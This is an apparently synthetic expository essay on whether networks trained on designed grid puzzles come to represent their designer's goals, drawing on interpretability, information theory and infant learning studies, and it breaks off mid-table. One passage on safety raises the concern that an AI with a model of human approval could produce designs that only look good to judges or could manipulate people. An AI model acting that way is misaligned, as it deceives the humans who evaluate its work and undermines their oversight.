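# Experimental tests for whether a domain-trained model represents its task designer's goals

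## What it means for a model to represent a designer's goals

A domain-trained model is a neural network that learns from scratch on data from one narrow field, such as board games or grid puzzles, and never sees general text. A designer still chooses its training data, usually for a reason. The network might come to represent that reason, or it might learn only the regularities that the choice leaves in the data. This matters for AI safety because some proposals depend on building capable systems that know nothing about people.

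Suppose a teacher wants a small network to learn the difference between inside and outside. The teacher makes a few thousand puzzles, each with some pairs of coloured grids showing before and after a change. The network has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, everything within a yellow frame turns green. In another, whatever lies outside the frame disappears. The teacher throws out puzzles that can be solved by colour alone and adds some in which the frame has a gap, but the network is given only the grids, not the reasoning behind them.

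Real networks come close to this. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network of 7 million parameters, on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and 160 more from a related set, ConceptARC. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, had made those 160 by hand, ten for each of 16 concepts such as "Inside and Outside" or "Count". They varied the puzzles within each concept because a solver can get a single puzzle right without grasping the concept. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, came closest to the teacher's case. They wrote a program that produces such puzzles in bulk, made 100 for each concept, and trained two small networks on them from scratch, TRM and an 18-million-parameter model called VARC.

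### From the goal to the grids

The teacher is the task designer, the person or program that chooses the tasks, their order and their rewards. The designer goal is what those choices are meant to achieve, which here is for the network to master containment. To achieve this goal, the teacher sets up a task generator, the process that produces the puzzles. The generator parameters are its hidden settings, which are the share of puzzles with a frame, how often the frame has a gap, and how hard the puzzles are. The generator produces a single task with one fixed rule, and the task produces the observed data, the coloured cells the network receives.

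Mondorf and colleagues implemented much the same chain in code. The concept comes first and limits which parts can be combined. The parts are a layout (a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers around it), a selector (the objects inside the rectangle) and an action (recolour them green). Together they form a small program that can generate any number of grids. The same action can serve many concepts. If the selector is changed to "objects above the reference object", for example, the puzzle belongs to "Above and Below" instead.

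Write G for the designer goal, θ for the generator parameters, T for the task and D for the data. The chain is then

G → θ → T → D

where each item depends only on the one before it. It follows that P(G | θ, D) = P(G | θ): someone who already knew the generator's settings would learn nothing more about the goal from the grids. So if two goals lead to the same settings, no quantity of puzzles will tell them apart. This is less exotic than it sounds. A teacher who wants networks to learn containment and an examiner who wants to catch networks that haven't learned it might pick identical puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues used one set for both jobs, testing large pretrained models on it and training small ones. (A designer who watches the network's mistakes and picks the next task in response adds an arrow back to θ, and the order of the tasks may then hold evidence of purpose that fixed settings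 would not.)

The puzzles do carry some information about the designer's goal. An independent annotator assigned one of 16 concept labels to each of the 1,600 puzzles and chose the intended label 96.75% of the time. But the annotator had the list of labels and a lifetime of experience with boxes. The network has neither, and it may do well using only surface statistics, the regularities in the tasks that it can learn without representing the rule or purpose that produced them. For example, ConceptARC's puzzles use black for empty background because people conventionally do. A network can learn that black always means background in these puzzles without representing anything about people.

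### How researchers look inside a network

Many of these networks learn by next-token prediction. The researcher divides the data into units called tokens, such as a coloured cell or a chess move, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the network so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability.

How useful it is for a model to represent the designer's goals depends largely on what the model is trained to predict. VARC and TRM produce an answer grid for a puzzle they are given, and nothing in their training rewards them for predicting which puzzle comes next. A network that predicts the full sequence of tasks has to predict the designer's next choice, so representing the reasons for that choice is more useful to it.

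Meta-learning means training a network on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020), each task is a 7 × 7 board of covered tiles. The player gets a reward for uncovering a red tile and a penalty for uncovering a blue one. A small grammar of chains, trees and loops generates the arrangement of red tiles that defines each task. A player who has learned the grammar can make a decent guess about a new board.

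Such a board is a held-out task, which the researcher keeps out of training and uses only for testing. New inputs to a task the model has trained on are a weaker test. Mondorf and colleagues tested VARC this way. Even on this weaker test, it got only 17.59% of the grids right with three training examples per task, compared with 77.4% with 24.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some variable from a network's activations, which are the numbers its internal units take on while it processes an input. Because the researcher trains the probe, it may find information that the network never uses. Researchers therefore also need a causal intervention, in which they edit the activations and check whether the network's output changes to match. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts the usual example, a network trained on sequences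 of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations, and when researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted legal moves changed to fit it.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish roughly three meanings of "representation". In the first, an internal state carries information about something. In the second, the state holds that information in a format the rest of the system could use, which researchers often test by checking whether a linear probe can read it. In the third, the system uses the information.

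In the loosest sense, one thing represents another if it depends on it, as a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Almost any network that learns from designed puzzles would represent the designer's goal in this sense, because its activations depend on the grids and the grids depend on the goal. The question becomes interesting only if representing the goal also requires that the information be in a format the model can use and that the model actually use it.

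*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. A network that represents the teacher's goal should be able to misrepresent it, for example by treating the lesson as one about yellow things. It should then make consistent mistakes about which puzzles come next.

### Three claims of rising strength

"The network represents the designer's goal" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

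The weakest version is that the network tracks a parameter of the generator. Suppose the teacher raises the share of gapped frames from a tenth to a half. A network that tracks this share adjusts its predictions, and a probe can read the new value from its activations. The change doesn't need a purpose behind it, since the probe would work just as well if a random number generator had made it.

The results for VARC belong at this level. VARC learns a vector for each task, and Mondorf and colleagues measured how often the vectors for two tasks with the same label are closer together than the vectors for two tasks with different labels, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

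| Label shared by the tasks | Same-label tasks closer |
|---|---|
| Action | 86.2% |
| Concept | 70.8% |
| Layout | 57.1% |
| Selector | 54.8% |

The concept is the closest thing in the study to a designer's goal, and the concept score of 70.8% is well above chance. But half of the 16 concepts, such as "Extend to Boundary", are defined by their action, so part of that score may only reflect the action. The action score was still 86.4% when the puzzles were matched for visual similarity, which makes a purely visual explanation of that score less likely but doesn't separate concept from action. The study also describes the link between these vectors and the model's behaviour as correlational, since it included no interventions.

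A stronger claim is that the network represents a goal. A goal stays the same when the means to it change, so the natural test is to remove the usual means. Suppose the teacher's software can no longer draw frames. A network that represents the goal should give more probability to puzzles that teach containment some other way, perhaps with strips of cells lying between two markers, while one that only tracked the share of framed puzzles has little basis for predicting what the teacher will do instead.

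Infants pass a similar test. Hernik and Southgate (2012) found in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* that nine-month-olds expect an agent to keep pursuing its earlier goal when new options appear, even when they have no evidence of how the agent ranks those options.

A version of the test also applies to a network's internals. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, require a goal state to form before the action, to last through it, and to be "plastic", meaning that different means can achieve it in different settings. In a language model that writes code, they found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose output encoded the next step. When they copied that output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model wrote the same operation in C++, with an average success rate of about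 87%. The experiment is a good template for a changed-means test. But the goal was the model's own next step, which the prompt had spelled out, so the experiment has no bearing on whether networks represent the people who choose their tasks.

The strongest claim is that the network represents a designer who has the goal, which requires more than representing the goal itself. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of the infant research, reports that nine-month-olds treat an animated ball as trying to reach another ball if it jumps over a barrier that is really in the way. On one influential account, the "teleological stance", infants judge only whether the action is efficient given the obstacles, and need no view about what the ball believes. Similarly, a network could encode that its puzzles serve containment without encoding anyone who chose them.

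The teacher's beliefs, especially mistaken ones, would help distinguish a network that represents only the teacher's goal from one that also represents what the teacher thinks. Suppose the teacher wrongly thinks the network has mastered gapped frames and stops setting them. A network that represents only the goal should predict more gapped frames, since they are still needed. A network that predicts they will stop must either represent what the teacher thinks or have learned from earlier streams that such puzzles tend to run out after a while. An experiment would have to rule out the second explanation.

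### Representing a goal and pursuing it

None of these claims implies that the network wants anything. The infants who predict where an agent will go next are not trying to get there themselves. Some researchers want to build AI that can likewise predict without pursuing goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own. Such a system could still represent many people's goals, including its designer's.

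It is at least as common for a system to pursue a goal without representing it. Sen Sharma and colleagues mention the thermostat, which people describe as "trying" to keep a room warm whether or not anything inside it reflects an intention. In the loosest sense of the word, the dial setting does represent the target temperature, so the teacher's network may be a clearer example. It can learn containment, exactly as the teacher hoped, without representing that anyone hoped for it. High scores on the teacher's puzzles are therefore very weak evidence that the network represents the teacher's goal.

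The two can also occur together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moves through a grid towards a goal square. Probes on the agent's activations recover its position, the goal's location and the moves it plans.

### The designer and the agent in the data

In all of these studies, the goal belongs to an agent whose actions can be observed. The infants watch the agent move, and the grid agent's steps can be read directly. A task designer's actions don't appear in the data, and the only evidence about the designer is which tasks are present and which are missing.

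Representing the agents in the training data is different from representing the task designer's goals, as a chess example shows. A network trained on game records may come to represent the strength of the players, who are agents whose moves appear in the data. Suppose an editor selected only games that reach a rook endgame, so that the network would learn rook endgames. Unlike the players, the editor didn't care who won. A probe for player strength measures something about the players, so the editor's purpose needs a separate test, such as whether the network predicts what the editor would include once rook endgames run short.

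Grid puzzles have an advantage here because no player moves within them. If a network represents a purpose behind its puzzles, the experimenter cannot confuse a player's goals with the designer's.

### Why restricted systems raise the question

The safety interest in this question goes back to Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which called for more work on advanced AI that does not model humans. One of their reasons is that human models make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and human judges like the result. Their approval is better evidence that the design is good if the AI has no model of human approval, since an AI with such a model might produce a design that only looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an accurate model of human psychology makes manipulation much easier. One later version of the idea is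 to train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics.

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that even puzzle solving contains information about the people who designed the puzzles, which they saw as a difficulty with their own proposal. Grid puzzles support their point, because facts about human minds influenced which puzzles were made. ARC's puzzles assume knowledge of objects, small numbers and basic geometry that psychologists think people have from birth or early infancy, and *Less is More* describes them as meant to be easy for a human and hard for current AI. Moskvichev and colleagues built their puzzles from their own intuitions about human concepts.

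Later debate over the proposal added that grading a system's reasoning gives it more information about people than grading only its results. Networks like VARC are graded only on results, so most of their information about people has to come from the puzzles.

How worrying this is depends on which claim is true. If a network tracks a difficulty setting, it has learned something that a person happened to choose, and it is hard to see what harm it could do with that. It is more worrying if the network represents a designer with beliefs, some of them mistaken, because it then already has a crude model of a human mind, which the domain restriction was meant to prevent.

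## What accurate prediction requires a model to know about the designer

Training a network to predict favors representing the designer only where doing so lowers prediction error. We can calculate the size of this reduction for an ideal predictor, one that draws every correct inference from its data. The reduction is small within a single task and larger across many tasks, but a network can achieve nearly all of it without representing a purpose.

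### Within one task

Suppose three examples from one of the teacher's puzzles leave only one possible rule, which is to recolour whatever lies inside the frame. A network that has worked this out can fill in the next grid. It gains nothing from also knowing that the teacher puts frames in half of all puzzles, or why. The task "screens off" the generator:

P(D | T, θ) = P(D | T)

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of how models learn a new task from examples in their context, without any change to their weights. In the theory, each document has its own hidden variable, and another variable holds what the documents share. The theory assumes that the shared variable carries no information about a document beyond what the document's own variable carries. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and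 Van Roy, 2024) suggests the frequencies of different document types as an example of what is shared. These frequencies are a parameter of the generator, and the theory doesn't require that anyone chose them for a purpose.

Until the network has identified the task, though, learning the generator's settings does improve its predictions, because the settings determine which tasks are likely. Prediction loss is usually measured in bits. A network's loss is one bit if it gave probability 1/2 to what came next, and two bits if it gave 1/4. Suppose the teacher draws on 16 concepts, as ConceptARC does. If all 16 are equally likely, the loss from predicting which one a puzzle uses is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If containment comes up half the time and the other 15 concepts share the rest equally, a network that has learned these frequencies has an average loss of 2.95 bits. Learning the teacher's habits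 therefore reduces the loss by about one bit per puzzle, and the whole reduction comes early, before the network has identified the concept.

VARC and TRM can rarely gain even that bit, because they predict only the answer grid, and the examples in a well-made puzzle already determine the rule.

Screening off fails if the teacher chooses the examples as well as the rule. A teacher may include a gapped frame because it rules out a tempting mistake, in which case the examples carry information about the teacher's aims even for a network that already knows the rule. (Psychologists have a formula for how learners should reason about examples a teacher picked.) An experimenter can avoid this complication by fixing the rule first and then drawing the examples at random.

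### Across many tasks

The entropy of D, H(D), is the average number of bits an ideal predictor needs to encode D. The mutual information, I(G; D), is how many fewer bits it needs, on average, if it knows G in advance.

Consider a predictor that treats every task as unrelated to the others. It pays H(D) each time, or N·H(D) over N tasks. A predictor that remembers earlier tasks and uses them to infer the goal pays H(D₁…D_N). Assume that the tasks are independent of one another given the goal, and that they all come from the same distribution. Both totals then include N·H(D | G), which even someone who knew the goal would have to pay. They differ in what they add to it:

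N·H(D) = N·H(D | G) + N·I(G; D)

H(D₁…D_N) = N·H(D | G) + I(G; D₁…D_N)

Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from inferring the designer's goal:

gain = N·I(G; D) − I(G; D₁…D_N)

The forgetful predictor pays for its ignorance of the goal again on every task, while the predictor with a memory pays for it only once. (If the same goal could lead to several settings and the teacher picks one and keeps it, the formula holds with θ in place of G.)

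In a simple example, two designers are equally likely to have made a puzzle, and the model predicts only whether the puzzle contains a frame. One designer teaches containment and includes a frame with probability 0.8. The other teaches counting and includes one with probability 0.2. Without information about the designer, the best predictor assigns each outcome probability 0.5 and has an expected log loss of 1 bit. Given the designer's identity, the expected loss falls to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits. The difference, I(G; D), is about 0.28 bits per task.

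Over ten tasks, that comes to 2.78 bits. The ten tasks together provide roughly 0.93 bits of information about which designer chose them, so the gain is 2.78 − 0.93 ≈ 1.85 bits.

| Tasks | Saved by knowing the designer from the start (bits) | Revealed by the tasks about the designer (bits) | Gain from inferring the designer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
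| 5 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 0.93 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 27.81 | 1.00 | 26.81 |

The first task brings no gain because the predictor has nothing to infer from yet. Later on, each new task brings a gain of close to the full 0.28 bits.

The table's third column also shows how many bits a network given the designer's identity at the start saves over one that has to infer it from the tasks. The total saving, I(G; D₁…D_N), is at most H(G), the initial uncertainty about the goal, however long the stream of tasks runs. For two equally likely designers, H(G) is one bit.

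Jeon and colleagues prove a similar result in a more general setting. If each of the N tasks has L tokens, the avoidable error per token of an ideal predictor is

I(θ; D₁…D_N) / (N·L) + I(T; D | θ) / L

The left term is the added loss from having to learn the generator's settings. If the settings are discrete, this term is at most H(θ)/(N·L), so it shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows. The right term is the added loss from having to recognise each new task, which the network incurs however many tasks it has seen.

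In the example, a network can make ideal predictions by keeping a running tally of framed minus frameless puzzles, which most people would not call a model of a designer. Each framed puzzle multiplies the odds of the containment teacher by four and each frameless puzzle divides them by four, so the tally holds everything the past tasks reveal about who chose them. The calculation would be the same if the two "designers" were two settings of a random number generator, so a prediction objective rewards the network only for tracking generator parameters.

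The calculation leaves out designers who watch the learner and react to it, because their tasks are not independent given the goal. Even with such a designer, a predictor does not have to represent the designer and the learner separately. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that a single hidden Markov model, a system that moves by chance between hidden states, can produce the joint behaviour of two agents in a feedback loop.

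### A goal that never changes

Many networks have one designer, or one team, whose goal G stays the same throughout training. In that case, H(G) across the training contexts is zero, and so is every term in the gain formula that measures information about G.

A network trained only on the containment teacher's puzzles soon learns that 80% of them have frames. From then on, its best prediction for the next puzzle is an 80% chance of a frame, whatever came before. It can store this in its weights as a fixed bias, so it needs no internal state to track the teacher. If a network instead trains on puzzles from both teachers, with one teacher per context, its prediction should start at 50%, rise to 68% after one framed puzzle and 76% after two, and drop back to 68% if a frameless one follows. These updates require an internal state that carries its current estimate of which teacher designed the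 puzzles.

A goal that never varies is a serious problem for probes. If the designer's goal is containment in every context, a probe can score 100% by always outputting "containment", whatever the activations are. The goal has shaped the network's weights, but only as a fixed prior over tasks, so there is no variable for a probe to read.

Jeon and colleagues provide the nearest formal support for this. They show that after enough pretraining documents, nearly all the avoidable error in a new context comes from working out that context's task, because the model has already learned what the documents share. They don't discuss designers or probes, so the rest is inference. The inference also assumes an ideal predictor, and a real network may carry information it doesn't need. For example, it might compute how well each puzzle illustrates containment, and a probe could read that. But that would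 still be a fact about the puzzle, since the designer's goal is the same for all of them.

One solution is to vary the goal between contexts. The network then has to infer which designer each stream comes from, which gives a probe a variable to predict. But the experimenter has created the need for that variable. A positive result would show that a network can track which designer is at work when its training rewards this, which is weak evidence about ordinary networks with a single designer.

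The alternative is to train separate networks under different designers and compare them. Each network is then trained under one fixed goal, as usual. Because the networks differ in their weights, the natural comparison is between their predictions, for instance after all of them have received the same opening puzzles. The experimenter needs several networks per designer, because networks that start from different random weights differ even under the same designer. Even a reliable difference between designers may not be evidence that the networks represent goals, since a network that assigns frames a probability of 80% will disagree with one that assigns them 20% whether or not either represents its designer's goal.

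### Why the tasks don't fix the goal

A network can also predict a designer's choices perfectly even when the data don't determine what the designer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for agents whose actions an observer can watch, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function R, which captures what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R), which is what the agent does in each situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

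Their argument was about an AI that watches people to learn what they want. It also applies to a task designer, even though the designer's only visible actions are choices of tasks. When adapted to the teacher, their constructions give at least four descriptions of the same puzzles.

| What the teacher wants | How the teacher chooses |
|---|---|
| The network to learn containment | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
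| Nothing at all | By habit, whatever the goal |
| To set exactly these puzzles | By doing whatever is most rewarding right now |
| The network never to learn containment | By reliably picking the means that a teacher of containment would pick |

All four predict the same puzzles in every situation, so collecting more puzzles doesn't help tell them apart. Neither does watching the teacher under new conditions, the usual remedy in this field.

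Assuming that the designer is competent greatly reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that, if an agent chooses better actions with higher probability by a known rule, its behaviour determines its rewards only up to a "potential", an amount that depends on the agent's situation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this is because choices depend only on the differences in value between the available options, so raising every option's value equally changes nothing. However, prediction doesn't always require determining the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments is enough to carry an inferred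 reward over to a new one. By analogy, a network that sees its designer work under many different restrictions has a better chance of learning something that holds under the next restriction.

The designer's beliefs are also unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows an agent's objective but has to guess its model of the world. In their example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the AI has done so far but favour opposite treatments for these patients. Observers can sometimes rule out particular choices, and are more likely to do so if the new condition was already common in the earlier data.

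The same difficulty affects the test in which the teacher's software can no longer draw frames. The earlier puzzles may not determine what a containment teacher would do next, so a network that fails to predict the switch to strips of cells may have made no mistake. The test is fairer if the network has already seen the teacher lose other tools.

### Comparing a purpose with a mechanism

It may be easier to ask whether any goal explains a stream better than a mechanism does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. If a system receives inputs x and produces outputs y, the probability that it is an agent is

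P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

M_d is the average probability that many mechanical descriptions give to the observed outputs, weighted by each description's prior probability. M_g is the same kind of average over goals. For each goal, the calculation assumes an agent that usually takes a best action towards the goal but sometimes makes a mistake. The formula gives the two kinds of explanation equal prior weight.

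The experiment used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a possible goal. The mechanical descriptions were rules based on the triangle's last move and whatever is directly in front of it. The scores below are negative natural log probabilities, so lower is better.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a mechanism | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
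|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Mechanism |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Mechanism (probability 0.92) |

The direct route's gap of 6.85 means a goal explains it more than 900 times as well as a mechanism does. The clumsy route also counts as an agent's, which is encouraging because real designers also take clumsy routes.

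The answer depends heavily on which hypotheses the test includes. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.14 against 64.49 for the device explanation, where lower is better, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent explanation's score fell to 30.30 and the triangle looked like an agent. A test that assumes a fixed goal could likewise mistake a designer for a device if the designer moves on to a new lesson halfway through a stream.

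A long list of mechanisms causes the opposite problem: it limits how strong the evidence for an agent can be. A program that computes goal-directed behaviour is itself a mechanism, so if the list includes every possible program, weighted by length, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs, which weakens this effect.

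The triangle is an agent whose moves are the data. To apply the formula to a task designer, y would have to be the sequence of tasks, and the mechanisms would have to include random generators that produce tasks at the same frequencies as the designer. If such a generator and the purposeful explanation assign the same probability to every sequence of tasks, the data never change the odds between them. *Agents and Devices* also sets aside what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the design stance, predicting a thing from what someone built it to do. This leaves out cases like a puzzle generator, which can be a simple device and still have a designer with a purpose.

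An experimenter who wrote the designer's goal at least doesn't have to search for it among possible goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of how goal-directed a system is with respect to a known utility function or a class of utility functions.

### What simplicity can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data fails for goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The odd descriptions of the teacher are short by this measure because each one is just the policy with a line or two of code added. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds very little code. A description that people would find reasonable has to include which of a person's habits are biases and how strong each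 bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer, and they give arguments but no proof. They accept that the result depends on the programming language, since someone could build a language in which the right description is the shortest.

The conjecture looks like the weakest part of the argument. Even a very complicated goal can be part of the shortest program for someone's behaviour, if the behaviour comes from pursuing that goal. The shortest way to generate a teacher's puzzles may well be to compute what would teach containment. The odd descriptions would then be slightly longer, because each would have to contain that computation and add something to it. The argument may also prove too much. One can "explain" the universe by putting its whole history into the initial conditions and having the laws of physics do nothing, yet physicists rely on simplicity without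 trouble.

A defender can answer that physicists mostly use simplicity to choose between theories that will eventually make different predictions, whereas the four descriptions of the teacher will always make the same ones. The description with both signs reversed is especially hard to rule out, because it contains the same computation as the correct one. Even if the correct description is the shortest, it may be shorter by only a few symbols, and no later observation can strengthen the case for it over the others. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem, since the description of a teacher who acts purely by habit takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

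Simplicity probably helps a predictor choose a goal over a list of habits when the goal gives the same predictions with a shorter description. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. Similarly, "teaches containment" could replace a separate table of frequencies for every restriction the teacher might work under. A network with limited capacity might find that shorter description, but experiments are needed to test whether real networks do.

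Simplicity doesn't help much in choosing between descriptions that make all the same predictions, and a network doesn't need to choose between them in order to predict. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict them and attributing preferences to satisfy them. Armstrong and Mindermann think the second purpose requires "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want and what counts as rational, which an observer can't get from observation alone. People share many of these assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about one another's motives. A network trained only on coloured grids has no obvious source for them.

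The experimenter is better off, because the experimenter already knows the designer's goal and can look inside the network. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the value of looking inside with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls against a confident opponent, Bob. In one version, Alice wants the money, so her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, so her program estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Her action is the same in both versions, but anyone who can read the program can tell which goal she has, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. The variables in a neural network have no names, so the experimenter needs causal interventions to find out what each one means.

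## Experiments on how people infer why examples were chosen

People often draw conclusions from someone's choice to show them one thing and not another. Psychologists test for this by keeping the examples the same and changing only what learners believe about how someone chose them. If learners then reach different conclusions, the examples alone can't explain the difference. The person choosing the examples in these studies resembles a task designer more than a chess player does, because that person contributes to the data by selecting examples.

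### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

Under weak sampling, the picker chooses examples without regard to the concept, and the learner is told whether each one fits. Under strong sampling, the picker draws at random from the examples that fit the concept. Under pedagogical sampling, the picker chooses the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right concept.

*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) illustrates weak and strong sampling with a biological property, "leptine". A learner is told that dogs and wolves produce leptine and must infer which other animals do. Under weak sampling, someone picked the two animals at random, and the evidence supports "all canines" and "all mammals" equally. Under strong sampling, a helpful teacher drew them from a list of leptine producers. If the list contains 36 canine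 species, the chance of drawing a wolf and then a dog is 1/36 × 1/35, or 1 in 1,260. If it contains 5,000 mammals, the chance is about 1 in 25 million, so the evidence favours canines over mammals by nearly 20,000 to 1.

Strong sampling has no preference among examples that fit, but teachers do. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, give the standard formula for a teacher's choice:

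P_Teacher(d | h) = P_Learner(h | d)^α / Σ_d′ P_Learner(h | d′)^α

Here h is the concept, d is a set of examples, and P_Learner(h | d) is how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing d. The sum runs over every set the teacher could show. The softmax parameter α controls how consistently the teacher picks the most helpful set. As α approaches 0, the choice becomes random. At α = 1, the teacher shows each set with probability proportional to the belief in h it would produce. As α grows without limit, the probability that the teacher shows the most helpful set approaches certainty.

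Suppose the concept is "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit it, and random draws from a finite list of even numbers would produce either with the same probability. But {2, 2, 2} also fits "the number 2". Suppose a learner considers only these two concepts, considers them equally likely at first, and assumes weak sampling. The learner's belief in "even numbers" stays at 1/2 after {2, 2, 2} but rises to 1 after {2, 18, 202}. A teacher of "even numbers" who can choose only between these two sets shows {2, 18, 202} with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 when α = 1, and 1/(1 + 1/16), or about 94%, when α = 4.

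Suppose the learner knows how this second teacher works and sees {2, 2, 2}. A teacher of "the number 2" would always show that set, but a teacher of even numbers would show it only one time in 17. The learner's belief in "even numbers" therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/18, just because the teacher didn't show the better set.

People choose differently when they teach. Ho and colleagues asked 60 people to move through a small grid to a goal. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner could learn its location by watching them. For two of the goals, one route revealed the destination earlier than another. The teachers took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. The result suggests that an intention to teach can leave a detectable trace in the data, although these participants were agents making the moves,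 not task designers.

### The same examples from different pickers

The best-known experiment that keeps the examples the same across conditions is Xu and Tenenbaum's (2007). Learners saw objects that fell into broad kinds, each divided into narrower ones, and had to work out what a new word meant. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word pointed out three objects of the same narrow kind. In the other, the teacher pointed out one object and the learner correctly guessed two more of that kind. Both groups had the same three examples, but only the teacher's decision to keep to one narrow kind gave learners a reason to think the word applied just to that kind.

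Learners applied the word more narrowly after the teacher's examples. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, put the original effect at d = 1.49 for 14 adults and 1.21 for 24 children, where d is roughly the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. They then ran the experiment five more times, with nearly 1,200 participants. The effect was in the predicted direction every time but was statistically significant only twice. Pooling all seven results gave d = 0.53, about a third of the original adult figure.

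The effect is probably real, but anyone copying the design should plan for a modest one. The two groups also differed in what they did as well as what they believed, because one made guesses and the other only watched. Lewis and Frank had to exclude people who guessed objects of a different kind. Those people may already have suspected a broad meaning, and if so, excluding them would have made the effect look smaller.

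People are usually more willing to extend a property to all mammals if dogs, rats and whales share it than if rabbits, raccoons and squirrels do, which psychologists call the diversity effect. Hayes and colleagues gave 184 adults the same target examples with one of two cover stories. Half read that someone had deliberately chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of things with the property. The other half read that a student had found them by opening a book at random pages.

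As the theory predicts, the diversity effect was larger in the group that believed the examples were chosen deliberately. That group was also more cautious overall, giving an average rating of 4.33 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.23 in the other group. However, around 30% of people in the deliberate-choice group showed little or no diversity effect. The study also can't separate strong sampling from teaching, since someone who picks examples to illustrate variety is already doing some teaching.

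Hayes and colleagues reinforced each cover story by placing suitable fillers between the target items. The "random" group saw odd mixtures such as chickens, condors and coconuts, and some of its fillers included things that lacked the property. Earlier studies had found that a cover story with matching fillers changed people's assumptions more than a story alone. The fillers are the most useful part of the method for testing a network, because they provide evidence through the data about whoever picked the examples.

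People seem to readily assume that someone chose the examples they are shown. In *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021) conclude from research on concept learning that people don't assume by default that examples were selected at random.

### Infants who hear no cover story

In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested 130 infants with an average age of 15 months. An experimenter took blue balls out of a box with a transparent front and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then handed the infant a yellow ball, which didn't squeak. An infant who expected it to squeak should squeeze it.

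| Balls in the box | Blue balls taken out | Predicted support for "all balls squeak" (L) | Infants who squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blue, 4 yellow | 3, by hand | 0.59 | 80% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | 1, by hand | 0.40 | 82% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | 2, by hand | 0.12 | 47% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | 3, by hand | 0.03 | 33% (38% in a repeat) |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | 3, shaken out | 1.00 | 76% |

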